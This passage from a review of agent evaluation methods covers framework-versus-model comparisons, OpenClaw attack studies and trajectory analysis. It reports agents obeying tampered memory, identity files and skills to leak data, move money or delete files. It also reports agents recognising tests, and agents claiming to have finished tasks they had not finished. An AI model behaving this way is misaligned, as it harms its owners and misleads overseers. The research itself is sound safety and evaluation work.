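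Most of these products differed in both model and framework, so their totals cannot separate the two. But Wang, Gao and colleagues tested OpenClaw with two models, and one of those models, Kimi K2.5, also ran in KimiClaw, a product from the model's own developer. Adding up their results by category gives three of the four cells in a table like the invented one:

| Requests carried out, of 205 | OpenClaw | KimiClaw |
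|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 40 | no figure |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50 | 84 |

Changing the model in OpenClaw added 10 successful attacks (about 5 percentage points), and changing the framework around Kimi K2.5 added 34 (about 17 points). If the requests are treated as independent, the margins of error are 8 and 9 points, so the first difference could easily be chance. Calculating the interaction would require results for the fourth combination of model and framework.

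The totals combine differences that go in opposite directions for different types of request. In OpenClaw, Kimi K2.5 carried out one of 12 requests to move from one computer to others on the network, compared with eight of 12 in KimiClaw. For requests to send data out, it carried out three of 15 in OpenClaw and none in KimiClaw. When both models ran in OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini refused all 14 requests for passwords and similar credentials, while Kimi K2.5 carried out four. But GPT-5.4 mini carried out slightly more of the requests to explore the system.

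Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between OpenClaw and KimiClaw to the framework's deeper use of tools and more permissive controls. This is plausible, but they did not vary those features one at a time. KimiClaw passes its requests to an OpenClaw gateway, so the two systems share a lot of code, and some of the gap may come from permissions or the machine. KimiClaw also filters out messages containing certain sensitive terms before they reach the agent, so the gap might have been larger without the filter.

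The percentages also don't measure what share of serious attacks would work. Of the 40 requests that OpenClaw carried out with GPT-5.4 mini, 26 were for information about the system or its network. Wang, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that administrators do many of the same things for legitimate reasons, and an agent that lists network settings for its owner may be carrying out a routine task.

The design's main weakness seems to be too little repetition. Wang, Gao and colleagues report more than 1,200 interactions, and trying each request once with each of six agents would produce 1,230. If most figures rest on one attempt per request, they don't show whether an agent that carried out a request would have refused it on another attempt.

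### Tampering with a live agent

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, kept the framework fixed and changed only the model. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini and connected it to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files. Because they controlled the accounts and kept payments in test mode, the agent could use real services without moving real money.

They chose 12 harmful outcomes, including leaks of private information, financial losses and deleted data. They tested each one first with an untouched agent and then after tampering with its memory, its identity files (such as SOUL.md and AGENTS.md) or its skills. In nearly all cases the tampering and the request that triggered the harm came in separate sessions, so the change had to persist from one session to the next. They ran each model through 88 cases five times, for a total of 1,760 runs.

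| Harmful outcomes (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 10.0 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Memory altered | 44.2 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 89.2 |
| Identity altered | 33.1 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 85.4 |
| Skills altered | 55.4 | 57.7 | 71.5 | 88.5 |

The model clearly matters, since Opus 4.6 caused harm half as often as Sonnet 4.5 when the memory had been altered. But tampering raised the rate for every model, and Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's architecture. This is convincing for skills, because a skill can contain a script that runs on the computer without the model reading it, so even a more careful model may be unable to refuse it. *SafeClawBench* also supports this conclusion. It tested five models on three agent platforms with 436 adversarial tasks, and malicious plugins succeeded every time, whatever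 the model. The evidence is weaker for memory, because Wang, Tu and colleagues tested only one framework, and a different way of storing or checking memories might have produced lower rates.

They also measured separately whether the agent accepted the harmful change and whether it then acted on it. GPT-5.4 accepted 96.2% of the changes to its identity files and Opus 4.6 accepted 65.4%. When the researchers made the changes themselves, GPT-5.4 caused harm in 76.2% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 60.8%. The advantage of Opus 4.6 on identity files therefore came from both steps, but more from the first.

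The most useful part of the design may be its control group, a set of harmless updates matched to the attacks, such as a note about a contact. Wang, Tu and colleagues added an instruction telling the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. The average share of attacks accepted fell from 87% to 5%, but the share of harmless updates made also fell, from 100% to about 6%. Sonnet 4.5 let through a slightly larger share of the attacks than of the harmless updates. The instruction made the agents reluctant to change their files at all, without making them better at telling good changes from bad. Fewer harmless updates would have been lost if an owner had been there to approve them.

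Another defence, a security skill that gave Sonnet 4.5 a checklist to go through before acting, cut the rate of harm to 9.2% with altered identity files and to 17.5% with altered memory. The rate was still 63.8% with altered skills, which fits the explanation that some scripts run without the model reading them.

The figures for untouched agents are the least certain. They come from 12 scenarios run five times each, so the 10.0% for Opus 4.6 means six harmful runs out of 60. Repeating 12 scenarios is also less informative than running 60 different scenarios once each. Wang, Tu and colleagues counted a run as safe whenever the agent stopped to ask for confirmation, so an owner who approves every request without reading it would see more harm than the table shows.

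### ShellBench and everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do ordinary errands, such as choosing a restaurant or answering a clinic's email. It covered 12 models in five frameworks, but one model did not run in one framework, which left 59 combinations. Each combination attempted 100 tasks three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts), for a total of 53,100 runs.

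OpenClaw's maker ran this test, and OpenClaw was one of the five frameworks tested. Vincent Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation, and six of the paper's authors maintain OpenClaw. OpenAI, a major donor to the foundation, developed three of the models, including the one that graded most of the answers.

The team started from more than 10 million requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share. They sorted these into groups, and developers wrote a task for a typical request. Each agent received a short request and a workspace that typically held nearly 200 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. An agent passed only if it met all of the task's criteria, which covered correctness and safety.

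| Attempts passed (%) | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 55.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7 | 56.0 | 44.6 | 49.4 | 38.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.3 | 19.7 | 17.3 | 21.3 | 15.1 |
| Average of 11 models | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |

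The three leading models passed between 61% and 63% of attempts on average. Failed attempts were often nearly right. In the restaurant task, the agent had to find a place that four friends could reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files behind its decision. It chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152. Another 331 failed only because the agent didn't name all the required files. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, a press article on the launch, that 51% of the failures involved missing information, and that the agent had already found that information in 87% of those cases.

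OpenClaw had the highest average, but it beat Pi by only 0.01 percentage points. When Koc and colleagues rescored the answers without the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated records, OpenClaw fell from first place to fourth and Codex rose from fourth to first. The order of the top four therefore means very little, even on the evidence in the foundation's own paper. Claude Code was last under both scorings.

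### What three attempts reveal

ShellBench also shows that one average does not fully describe reliability. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least one of three attempts on 75.1% of tasks, and all three on 48.8%. The last two figures come from the same three attempts, although Rubio-Licht described them as a 75% success rate that dropped to 49% when the test was repeated.

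If every task had the same 62.5% chance of success, Astra would have passed at least one attempt on about 95% of tasks and all three on about 24%. The real figures are much closer together, so the tasks differ a lot in difficulty. At a given effort level, Astra completed about half of them every time, failed about a quarter every time, and was inconsistent on the rest. More attempts would help a researcher understand the inconsistent group, but adding new tasks would be a better way to estimate how Astra does on everyday tasks in general.

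### Does the model or the framework matter more?

Koc and colleagues did the same calculation as in the worked example, using the 11 models that ran in all five frameworks. The model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in pass rates, the framework for 0.4%, and their interaction and random noise together for 4.0%. But the models varied widely, from GPT-6 Luna, which passed 18.8% of attempts, to Astra. With only the five best models, the model's share fell to 65.6% and the framework's rose to 16.5%. These figures are probably more useful for someone choosing between leading models.

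*UniClawBench* (2026), another benchmark for OpenClaw and similar agents, reaches the opposite conclusion. In its results for separate capabilities, the choice of framework had a stronger influence than the choice of model. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because each covers a particular selection of models, frameworks and tasks. Whether the model or the framework matters more depends on that selection.

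The interaction between model and framework can also change which model scores higher. In ShellBench, Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 percentage points in Pi and trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard has a smaller example from mid-2026. In Terminus 2, a framework from the benchmark's own developers, Claude 5 Fable led GPT-5.5 80.4% to 78.2%. When each model ran in its own company's framework, GPT-5.5 led 83.4% to 83.1%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so either lead could be due to chance.

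An interaction between model and framework sometimes has a mundane explanation. Muse Wonder Full, a model from Meta, passed 56.0% of ShellBench attempts in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. It left no files in 18.9% of its Claude Code runs, compared with almost none of its Pi runs. This looks more like a compatibility problem than a difference in how well the model understood the tasks. A researcher who finds a large interaction should read some of the trajectories before theorizing about it.

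Agents with similar scores can also behave differently. Agents in Claude Code made 59% more tool calls than each model's own average. The average run cost an estimated $0.29 in Pi and $0.53 in OpenClaw. For researchers studying how agents behave, and not only how often they succeed, the framework may matter much more than the pass rates suggest.

ShellBench again found that safety depended heavily on the model and only slightly on the framework. At least one safety criterion was failed in 15.7% of runs. The average was 17.5% in Claude Code and 14.5% in Codex, but among runs that left files, it was between 14.3% and 14.7% in all five frameworks. The larger framework effect between OpenClaw and KimiClaw is compatible with this result because the two studies tested different things. ShellBench's criteria mostly cover errors of judgement in ordinary tasks, such as including private information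 in a reply, while Wang, Gao and colleagues sent requests that could succeed only if the framework allowed the agent to carry them out.

None of these comparisons shows which part of a framework is responsible. Switching from OpenClaw to Pi changes the prompt, the tools and the surrounding code at once, as Koc and colleagues point out. The next step is to change one part at a time, for example by giving OpenClaw a shorter system prompt and leaving the tools unchanged.

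### Keeping both sides fixed

A reliable comparison depends on researchers holding constant whatever they don't mean to change. The framework is fairly easy to hold constant. Koc and colleagues list each framework's release number and, for the open-source ones, the identifier of the exact code. OpenClaw users also need to save the workspace files, installed skills and settings.

Keeping the model constant is harder, since a company can change what runs behind its paid interface. Requests for the same model may also go to different providers. In ShellBench, requests for Kimi K3.1 Pro could go to its developer or to another hosting company, whose setup may not be identical. Koc and colleagues tied the two DeepSeek models to a single provider, but left out the combination of Hermes and one of these models because Hermes could not do this without changes to its code. This was sensible, because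 a modified Hermes would no longer have been the framework the other models used.

All the runs took place within two weeks, which limits the time for hidden changes but doesn't rule them out. Researchers can reduce the risk further by mixing the order of the runs. If they finish one model before starting the next, a change at one company could look like a difference between models. They can also repeat a few reference tasks at the start and end of the study to see whether the results have drifted.

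Papers should also report the model's settings, which may matter more than the framework. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.8% of ShellBench attempts at its lowest effort level and 48.9% at its highest, a gap many times larger than the one between the best and worst framework averages. Outsiders will not be able to check the results for Muse Wonder Full, because Meta provided the model through a private connection.

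### Automated graders

People couldn't read every answer from 53,100 runs, so GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of ShellBench's 100 tasks and ordinary code graded the other ten. To check the model's grading, Koc and colleagues asked people to judge a sample of its decisions without seeing its verdicts. People and the model agreed on 89.9% of the 278 cases with a usable human answer. People disagreed with 16 of the model's 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes, so on this sample it was too strict more often than too lenient.

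Small grading errors add up when an answer has to meet every criterion. If a grader wrongly fails a correct answer on 2% of criteria, and the errors are independent, a perfect answer to a task with eight criteria would fail about 15% of the time. ShellBench's real rate of wrongly failed answers is unknown, because the human check covered single criteria and not whole answers. In a separate check, six of 40 answers received both a pass and a fail when the automated grading was repeated.

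A strict grader does little harm to a comparison if it is equally strict with all answers. But the grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, also took part in the test and may grade answers like its own more generously. It came within 1.1 percentage points of first place, so even a slight preference could affect the order at the top. Nothing published so far shows such a preference, and regrading a sample with another company's model would be an inexpensive way to check.

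The scoring criteria can also cause problems. In the tasks meant for publication, the safety criterion that agents failed most often required a plan for a child's school pickup. It failed 79.5% of answers, including any that never mentioned the pickup. Koc and colleagues found that for six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in these tasks, not mentioning the topic was enough to fail, so their safety score partly measures completeness.

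Where possible, checking what happened is better than asking a model to judge it. Wang, Tu and colleagues checked whether the email had arrived, whether Stripe had recorded the refund or whether the file was missing from the disk. Agents also shouldn't have access to the graders. *WildClawBench*, which gives the same 60 tasks to agents in four frameworks, adds its grading files only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't read the answers.

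### Agents that recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in April 2026 that an OpenClaw agent could work out a good deal about its test environment. An agent that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better in the test, and researchers would then underestimate how often it fails.

This could also distort a comparison. If one model recognises tests more often than another, it may look safer without being safer. The framework can have the same effect, because it determines how much information the model gets about the computer it is running on.

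Realistic tasks make a test harder to recognise, but it is difficult to remove every clue. The messages in ShellBench's restaurant task discuss dinner "tonight" and are dated 30 June 2026, but the team ran the tests in November. Unless they reset the computer's clock, an agent that checked the date could notice the mismatch. Wang, Tu and colleagues used live services, which are harder to tell from real life, though an agent might notice that the payment account is in test mode.

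Researchers can search the trajectories for statements by the model that it may be in a test, but a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. A stronger check is to run the same tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible, and to treat the version as a third factor alongside the model and the framework. If the agent behaves better when the signs are obvious, the ordinary results are probably too optimistic. If it behaves the same in both, recognising a test may not change its behaviour, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

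## Learning from recorded runs

A controlled test can show that one agent fails more often than another, but researchers read the trajectories, the records of each run, to find out how it fails. They often don't need to run any agents themselves, because many teams that submit results to public benchmarks also publish their trajectories.

Turning a trajectory into evidence takes several steps. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, give a simple example. An agent has to add up some figures and save a report. It gets the total right and stops, but never saves the file. A researcher might proceed like this:

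1. Collect many runs, including successful ones, and convert them to one format.
2. Mark the first decisive error in each failed run. *AgentRx* (2026) defines this as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. In the example, it is the step where the agent stopped without saving, since the calculation was fine.
3. Group similar errors into failure modes. This run belongs with one where an agent queried a database and never exported the answer. It doesn't belong with one where the agent tried to save and the computer refused, although the file is missing in both.
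4. Have other people label the same runs independently, and measure how often they agree.
5. Test the proposed cause on new tasks with different data and a different file format, but the same need to save something at the end.

Researchers usually derive the categories from the runs. They describe each error in their own words, merge similar descriptions, and continue until new runs produce no new categories. *AgentRx* froze the definitions at that point, before labelling the remaining runs, so that the researchers could not adjust a category to suit each new case.

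### OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus on the same bugs

Coding agents are convenient for this kind of research because automated tests determine whether a run succeeded. In the benchmark SWE-bench, an agent receives a software project and a description of a real bug from GitHub, and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. SWE-bench Lite is a smaller selection of these problems, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 that people checked beforehand.

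Researchers use the open-source frameworks OpenHands and SWE-agent for coding tasks, much as they use OpenClaw for everyday tasks. OpenHands gives the model a file editor and a shell in a sandbox, and SWE-agent gives it similar tools. A stripped-down descendant of SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent, is popular in research because it adds so little to the model. A newer framework, Prometheus, builds a map of the project's code and searches it for context.

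Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared runs by OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus. They took the OpenHands and SWE-agent runs from a public archive and the Prometheus runs from Prometheus's own logs. They counted every thought, action and result as a separate step, and checked whether the agent's final fix changed all the files that the project's own fix had changed.

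| Agent and problem set | Average steps, successful runs | Average steps, failed runs | Right files, successful runs | Right files, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Lite | 61 | 80 | 93.5% | 79.8% |
| SWE-agent, Lite | 158 | 178 | 95.9% | 81.4% |
| Prometheus, Lite | 87 | 136 | 97.3% | 72.5% |
| OpenHands, Verified | 54 | 99 | 93.6% | 62.7% |
| SWE-agent, Verified | 152 | 180 | 92.2% | 59.3% |
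| Prometheus, Verified | 147 | 221 | 95.8% | 67.1% |

Failed runs were longer than successful ones in all six comparisons, by 13% to 83%. Agents probably take longer on harder bugs and also fail on them more often, so this doesn't show that length causes failure. Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that stopping long runs early could save computing time. This looks difficult for SWE-agent. Its failed runs on Lite were 20 steps longer on average, but the standard deviation was more than 50 steps in both groups, so a limit that stopped many failing runs would also stop many that would have succeeded.

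Most failed runs changed the right files, and Majgaonkar and colleagues conclude that agents often fail in the detailed reasoning rather than in navigating the project. The evidence for this is weaker on Verified than on Lite, because between 33% and 41% of failed runs on Verified missed at least one of the files. The measure considers only the final fix, so an agent that read the right file but edited a different one counts as having missed it.

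The results for functions, the smaller units within a file, are harder to interpret because there is often more than one way to repair a bug. Only 21% to 34% of successful fixes changed all the functions that the project's own fix had changed, but changing a different function isn't necessarily a mistake.

The differences between the three agents are weak evidence about their frameworks, because each ran on a different model. SWE-agent used Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenHands used an older Claude Sonnet, and Prometheus used GPT-4o on Lite and Devstral Medium on Verified. One of the researchers, He Ye, also helped develop Prometheus.

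Reading individual runs closely gives a better idea of how agents fail. In one case, Pylint, a program that checks Python code, was checking files that users had told it to skip. All three agents worked out that Pylint filtered out those files too late. OpenHands fixed the bug. SWE-agent's first edit made Pylint skip every file, and it got stuck debugging. Prometheus hit a limit on repeated steps before writing a fix. The benchmark records the same result for both failed runs, although SWE-agent needed a better edit and Prometheus might have succeeded with a higher limit.

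### Repairs that pass their tests

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for silent failures, their term for agent-written code that passes its functional tests but contains a security vulnerability. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini. MetaGPT, ChatDev, AutoGen and AgentCoder divide the work among several agents with roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer. OpenHands, Aider and mini-SWE-agent use a single agent.

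Bai and colleagues excluded 20 runs without valid output, which left 1,030 trajectories. They checked whether each piece of code was valid Python and passed the functional tests. They then ran Bandit, a program that searches for known security problems, and calculated a risk score. The score rises, for example, when the code passes a user's input to a dangerous command, and falls slightly when it contains safeguards. In 252 runs, the code passed the functional checks but raised a security warning. Manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent failures.

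In one task, the code built a shell command from outside input, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

| Type of silent failure | Several agents (600 attempts) | One agent (450 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary protection missing | 54 | 28 |
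| Protection present but incomplete | 20 | 16 |
| New vulnerability introduced | 41 | 11 |
| Total | 115 | 55 |

Bai and colleagues report that incomplete protection made up 29% of silent failures for single agents and 17% for multi-agent frameworks, but its share of all attempts was almost equal (3.6% and 3.3%). New vulnerabilities differed more, occurring in 2.4% of attempts by single agents and 6.8% by multi-agent frameworks. ChatDev and MetaGPT generate extra material such as configuration files, which creates more places where a vulnerability can occur.

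They also found that reviewer agents rarely noticed the problem. This is partly because of how the researchers selected the cases. If a reviewer agent had caught a vulnerability and the engineer had fixed it, the run would not have been a silent failure, so it would not have been in the sample. To measure how often reviewers catch vulnerabilities, researchers would also need the runs where reviewers caught them.

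The 170 cases are about 17% of the runs, but this isn't an estimate of how often coding agents leave vulnerabilities. Every task concerned security, and Bai and colleagues chose some later tasks to find more examples of patterns they had already seen. They may also have missed vulnerabilities that set off neither warning. GPT-4o-mini is also a very old model now.

Nearly two thirds of the silent failures (107) came from 26 tasks. On each of these tasks, at least three frameworks left the same kind of vulnerability. The shared model may explain this, but so could the tasks or the prompts. Bai and colleagues kept the model fixed, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

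### How far two readers agree

The first author reviewed all 252 suspicious cases, so the count of 170 depends heavily on one person's judgement. As a check, a second author independently labelled each of 35 cases as a clear failure, a partial failure (some real but incomplete defence) or a false alarm.

| | Second reader: clear | Second reader: partial | Second reader: false alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
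| First reader: clear | 19 | 2 | 2 | 23 |
| First reader: partial | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| First reader: false alarm | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 6 | 9 | 35 |

The readers agreed on 28 of the 35 cases, or 80%. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, because both of them called most cases clear failures. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two readers, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

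Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both readers had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. The chance that both would say "clear" is 23/35 × 20/35 (0.376). For "partial" it is 4/35 × 6/35 (0.020), and for "false alarm" 8/35 × 9/35 (0.059). These add up to 0.454, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.454), or 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

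Researchers often call kappa values between 0.6 and 0.8 substantial. But with only 35 cases, the margin of error is roughly ±0.24, so the true value could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent. Kappa also depends on how common each label is, which makes it risky to compare kappas from different studies. For example, if two readers agree on 90% of runs and each labels 90% of them as fine, kappa is only 0.44.

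### The MAST classification and its successors

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which many later studies use. MAST groups 14 failure modes into three categories: system design problems, such as repeating steps or losing the conversation history; misalignment between agents, such as ignoring what another agent said; and failures to check the result.

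Cemri and colleagues derived the failure modes from 150 trajectories with the help of expert readers, whose agreement had a kappa of 0.88 according to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026). A language model then labelled a much larger collection, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts at 1,642 trajectories from seven frameworks. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model agreed with the experts 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The large collection is therefore good for finding common problems, but the measured share of each failure mode also reflects the model's labelling errors.

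Later researchers have changed MAST or found gaps in it. Bai and colleagues point out that it relies on visible signs, such as a crash or an unfinished task, and so misses silent failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adapts the classification to agents that have different owners and keep information private. Many OpenClaw agents are closer to this description than to the teams that Cemri and colleagues studied. The paper adds failure modes that can occur only with separate owners or private information. It leaves out three of the old ones, including repeated steps, on the grounds that they require a shared process. This seems doubtful for repetition, since Auto-GPT got stuck in loops without any other agents.

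Readers tend to agree less about how an agent failed than about what harm resulted. In *ATBench* (2026), three readers matched the benchmark's final labels for the source of the risk and the resulting harm in 84.7% of cases on average, but its labels for the failure mode in only 67.3%. Three readers in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.674 on which step was critical in coding runs, and a lower one on the type of error. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that readers of research agents' runs could agree more easily when an error left something concrete, such as code that contradicted the report, than when they had to assess the agent's judgement.

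The way runs are labelled can inflate agreement figures. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 coding runs, two people reached kappas between 0.78 and 0.94, but both started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have steered them towards the same answer. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), the final labels were unanimous because the readers discussed every disagreement until they settled it. Discussion may well improve the labels, but unanimity afterwards doesn't show how clear the cases were to begin with.

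### Whether the marked step is the cause

Even if all readers agree on where a run went wrong, they may all be mistaken. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this by restarting failed runs from the middle. They restored the files and conversation as they had been after a given step, let the agent continue many times, and counted how often it succeeded. They call this share the prefix value, V(hₜ), where hₜ is everything that happened up to step t. The drop at step t is then

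Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

Suppose an agent would succeed in 50% of continuations from step 11 and 45% from step 12, but only 10% from step 13. The drop of 35 percentage points makes step 13 the decisive one, even if the first error message doesn't appear until step 30.

Shen and colleagues ran mini-SWE-agent with an open Qwen model eight times on each of 150 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 77 of the problems in all eight runs and 28 in none. They chose failed runs from the 21 problems it had solved two to six times. They could reconstruct every step of 47 of these runs, and they made an average of 331 continuations for each.

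Shen and colleagues then asked four OpenAI models to read the same runs and mark the first mistake. Of the 162 answers that named a step, only seven named the one where the chance of success dropped most. They also measured the chance of success just before and just after 95 of the steps the models marked, and at 64 of them it did not fall. A person with a software background did only somewhat better. The researchers measured ten of the steps that person marked, and the chance of success did not fall at five of them.

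A marked step can be a real mistake without being decisive. The agent may usually recover from it, or its chance of success may already have been low because it was so likely to make the mistake. Some steps with no measured drop may also have had a real one, because with 16 continuations on each side, an estimated drop can be off by 30 percentage points or more. But this can't easily explain why so few answers named the decisive step.

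The difference matters when rescuing a failing run. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting at the point their measurements suggested would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a model had marked would slightly lower it. However, the method is expensive and requires an exact replay. They could reconstruct only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, and those agents worked without a network. An OpenClaw agent that has already sent an email would be much harder to return to its earlier state.

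Researchers should be equally careful with the reasons that agents give. A model may explain its answer without mentioning what influenced it, as Turpin and colleagues found with earlier models. If an agent writes that it is changing a function because of an error message, a researcher could remove the message, restart the run several times from that point, and see whether the agent still makes the change. If it does, the message was probably not the reason. Researchers should also check an agent's claim that it has finished a task, because agents in *Agents of Chaos* sometimes reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

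### ProbeAgent and new tests of an old failure

Huang and colleagues tested explanations another way. Their system, ProbeAgent, starts from 14 tasks in 10 existing benchmarks and uses a language model to build new tasks from them. When an agent fails one of the new tasks, the language model reads the trajectory and proposes a cause. It then builds sibling tasks, which keep the condition that supposedly caused the failure but change the data, the subject or the file format. If there are at least three siblings and the agent makes the same error in at least two thirds of them, ProbeAgent classifies the error as a general behaviour of that agent.

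Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and framework, with an explanation for each failure. The sibling tests covered only 119 of the 239 explanations proposed in that part of the study.

| Result of the sibling tests | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in at least two thirds of siblings | 20 |
| Error recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
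| Error recurred in none | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

About half of the 94 explanations with enough siblings did not recur at all, and only 21% met the standard for a general behaviour. An explanation that didn't recur may still be correct for the original run, since the cause could depend on a detail that the new tasks left out. But a researcher who had only read the trajectories could easily have presented all 94 as general weaknesses.

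The test was also fairly generous, because each agent could try a sibling several times and a single recurrence was enough to count. GPT-5.6 Sol built the tasks, explained the failures and decided whether an error had recurred, so an early misunderstanding could carry through to the end. Two people who checked 30 failures accepted the assigned description 90% of the time and rejected a similar but wrong one 83% of the time. This suggests that the descriptions fit the failures, but doesn't establish that the proposed causes are right.

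ProbeAgent also shows how much the number of failure modes depends on the method. It derived 536 descriptions from the 1,244 failures, while MAST has 14 modes. In a test on 961 of the failures, 264 fell into a broad category for incomplete work, and ProbeAgent split those 264 into 163 groups. Some of these distinctions are useful, because an agent that only plans an action needs a different remedy from one that acts but does not save. But many groups contained one or two failures, and only 27 included failures from more than one combination of model and framework. When Huang and colleagues removed a rule that kept loosely related failures apart, 505 groups merged into 23, one of which held 650 failures.

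### Faults in the framework and choices by the model

People who read trajectories may be too quick to blame the model for failures, because its output is the most visible part of the record. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) examines the software around the model, classifying 5,669 bug reports and 809 feature requests from AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT.

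In a sample of 1,000 bug reports, 76% described wrong or missing results and similar malfunctions, and only 5.5% described crashes. An earlier study of software for training neural networks found crashes in 51.4%. A faulty agent framework will therefore often keep running, and its errors may look like poor decisions by the model.

The most common cause was wrong configuration (18.9%). Developers' misuse of the framework's functions accounted for 13.6%, and changes that broke existing programs for 12.0%. Another 10.6% came from errors in converting structured data for storage or transfer. In 9.4%, the framework could not process the model's output, often because the format was wrong. Many of these problems are not faults in the framework's code. A wrong setting is usually the user's mistake, and when the model returns a badly formed tool request that the framework can't handle, both contribute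 to the failure.

With an open framework, a researcher can often find out whether the model or the framework was responsible for a mistake. One way is to feed the recorded model output back into the framework without calling the model. If the framework again runs the wrong command or loses the result, its code or settings are at fault. If it runs the right command and keeps the result, the researcher can check the context that the model received, correct any error in it, and call the model several more times. If the mistake disappears, the model was probably reacting to bad information. About 9% of the feature requests were for better ways to see what the framework was doing, which would make these checks easier.

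Bug reports can't show how often frameworks cause failures, because people report only what they notice and popular features attract more reports. Huang and colleagues measured this more directly and attributed 3.1% of 940 failures to the framework. That figure is probably too low for agents in general, because they checked their tasks before using them and could have put framework faults that looked like bad decisions in another category.

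### Wrong success labels and selected runs

These comparisons depend on the benchmark correctly separating successes from failures. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, concentrating on those that models often failed. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82, or 16% of the full set) had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a successful run may partly reflect memorization.

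Bad tests affect the studies above. In the data of Majgaonkar and colleagues, SWE-agent had 167 failed runs on Verified, and 99 of them changed the right files. Some of those may have been correct fixes that a bad test rejected. The measurements by Shen and colleagues depend on the same tests, so when an agent's chance of success suddenly falls, the agent may have chosen a good solution that the tests don't accept.

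Tests can also accept bad solutions. Huang and colleagues cite *SWE-Bench+*, a 2024 audit that attributed about a third of passing fixes to leaked answers and nearly another third to weak tests. In 565 of the 1,451 rounds of building tasks for ProbeAgent, their reviewer model found a shortcut that would pass without doing the intended work. Running a reference solution could not reveal these shortcuts, because the reference solution didn't use them.

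Published trajectories are also a selected sample. Teams choose which results to submit to a benchmark and are unlikely to submit a version that performed badly. Majgaonkar and colleagues could include only agents whose trajectories were available. Their results on fault location cover just 346 Prometheus runs on Verified, which has 500 problems. If most of the missing runs produced no fix, Prometheus's failures look better than they were.

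Researchers can create a similar problem by reading only failed runs. Suppose 60% of failed runs contain a repeated command. That is little evidence that repetition causes failure if 60% of successful runs contain one too. Shen and colleagues included ten successful runs without labelling them as successful, and two of the four models marked a mistake in eight of them. Some of these may have been real mistakes from which the agent recovered. A researcher who had given the same models only failed runs would probably have counted similar steps as causes of failure.

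## Observing large groups of agents

A trajectory records what one agent did in one run. Researchers studying how agents affect one another have mostly used Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026 and whose most common users are OpenClaw agents. It works much like Reddit, with agents publishing posts, commenting on them, voting them up or down, and creating communities called submolts. Within days, accounts had founded a religion called Crustafarianism, published manifestos against humanity and debated whether they were conscious. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the agents were really interacting and how much of the material came from people.

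### How an agent joins and what researchers can collect

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, explain how an OpenClaw agent gets onto Moltbook:

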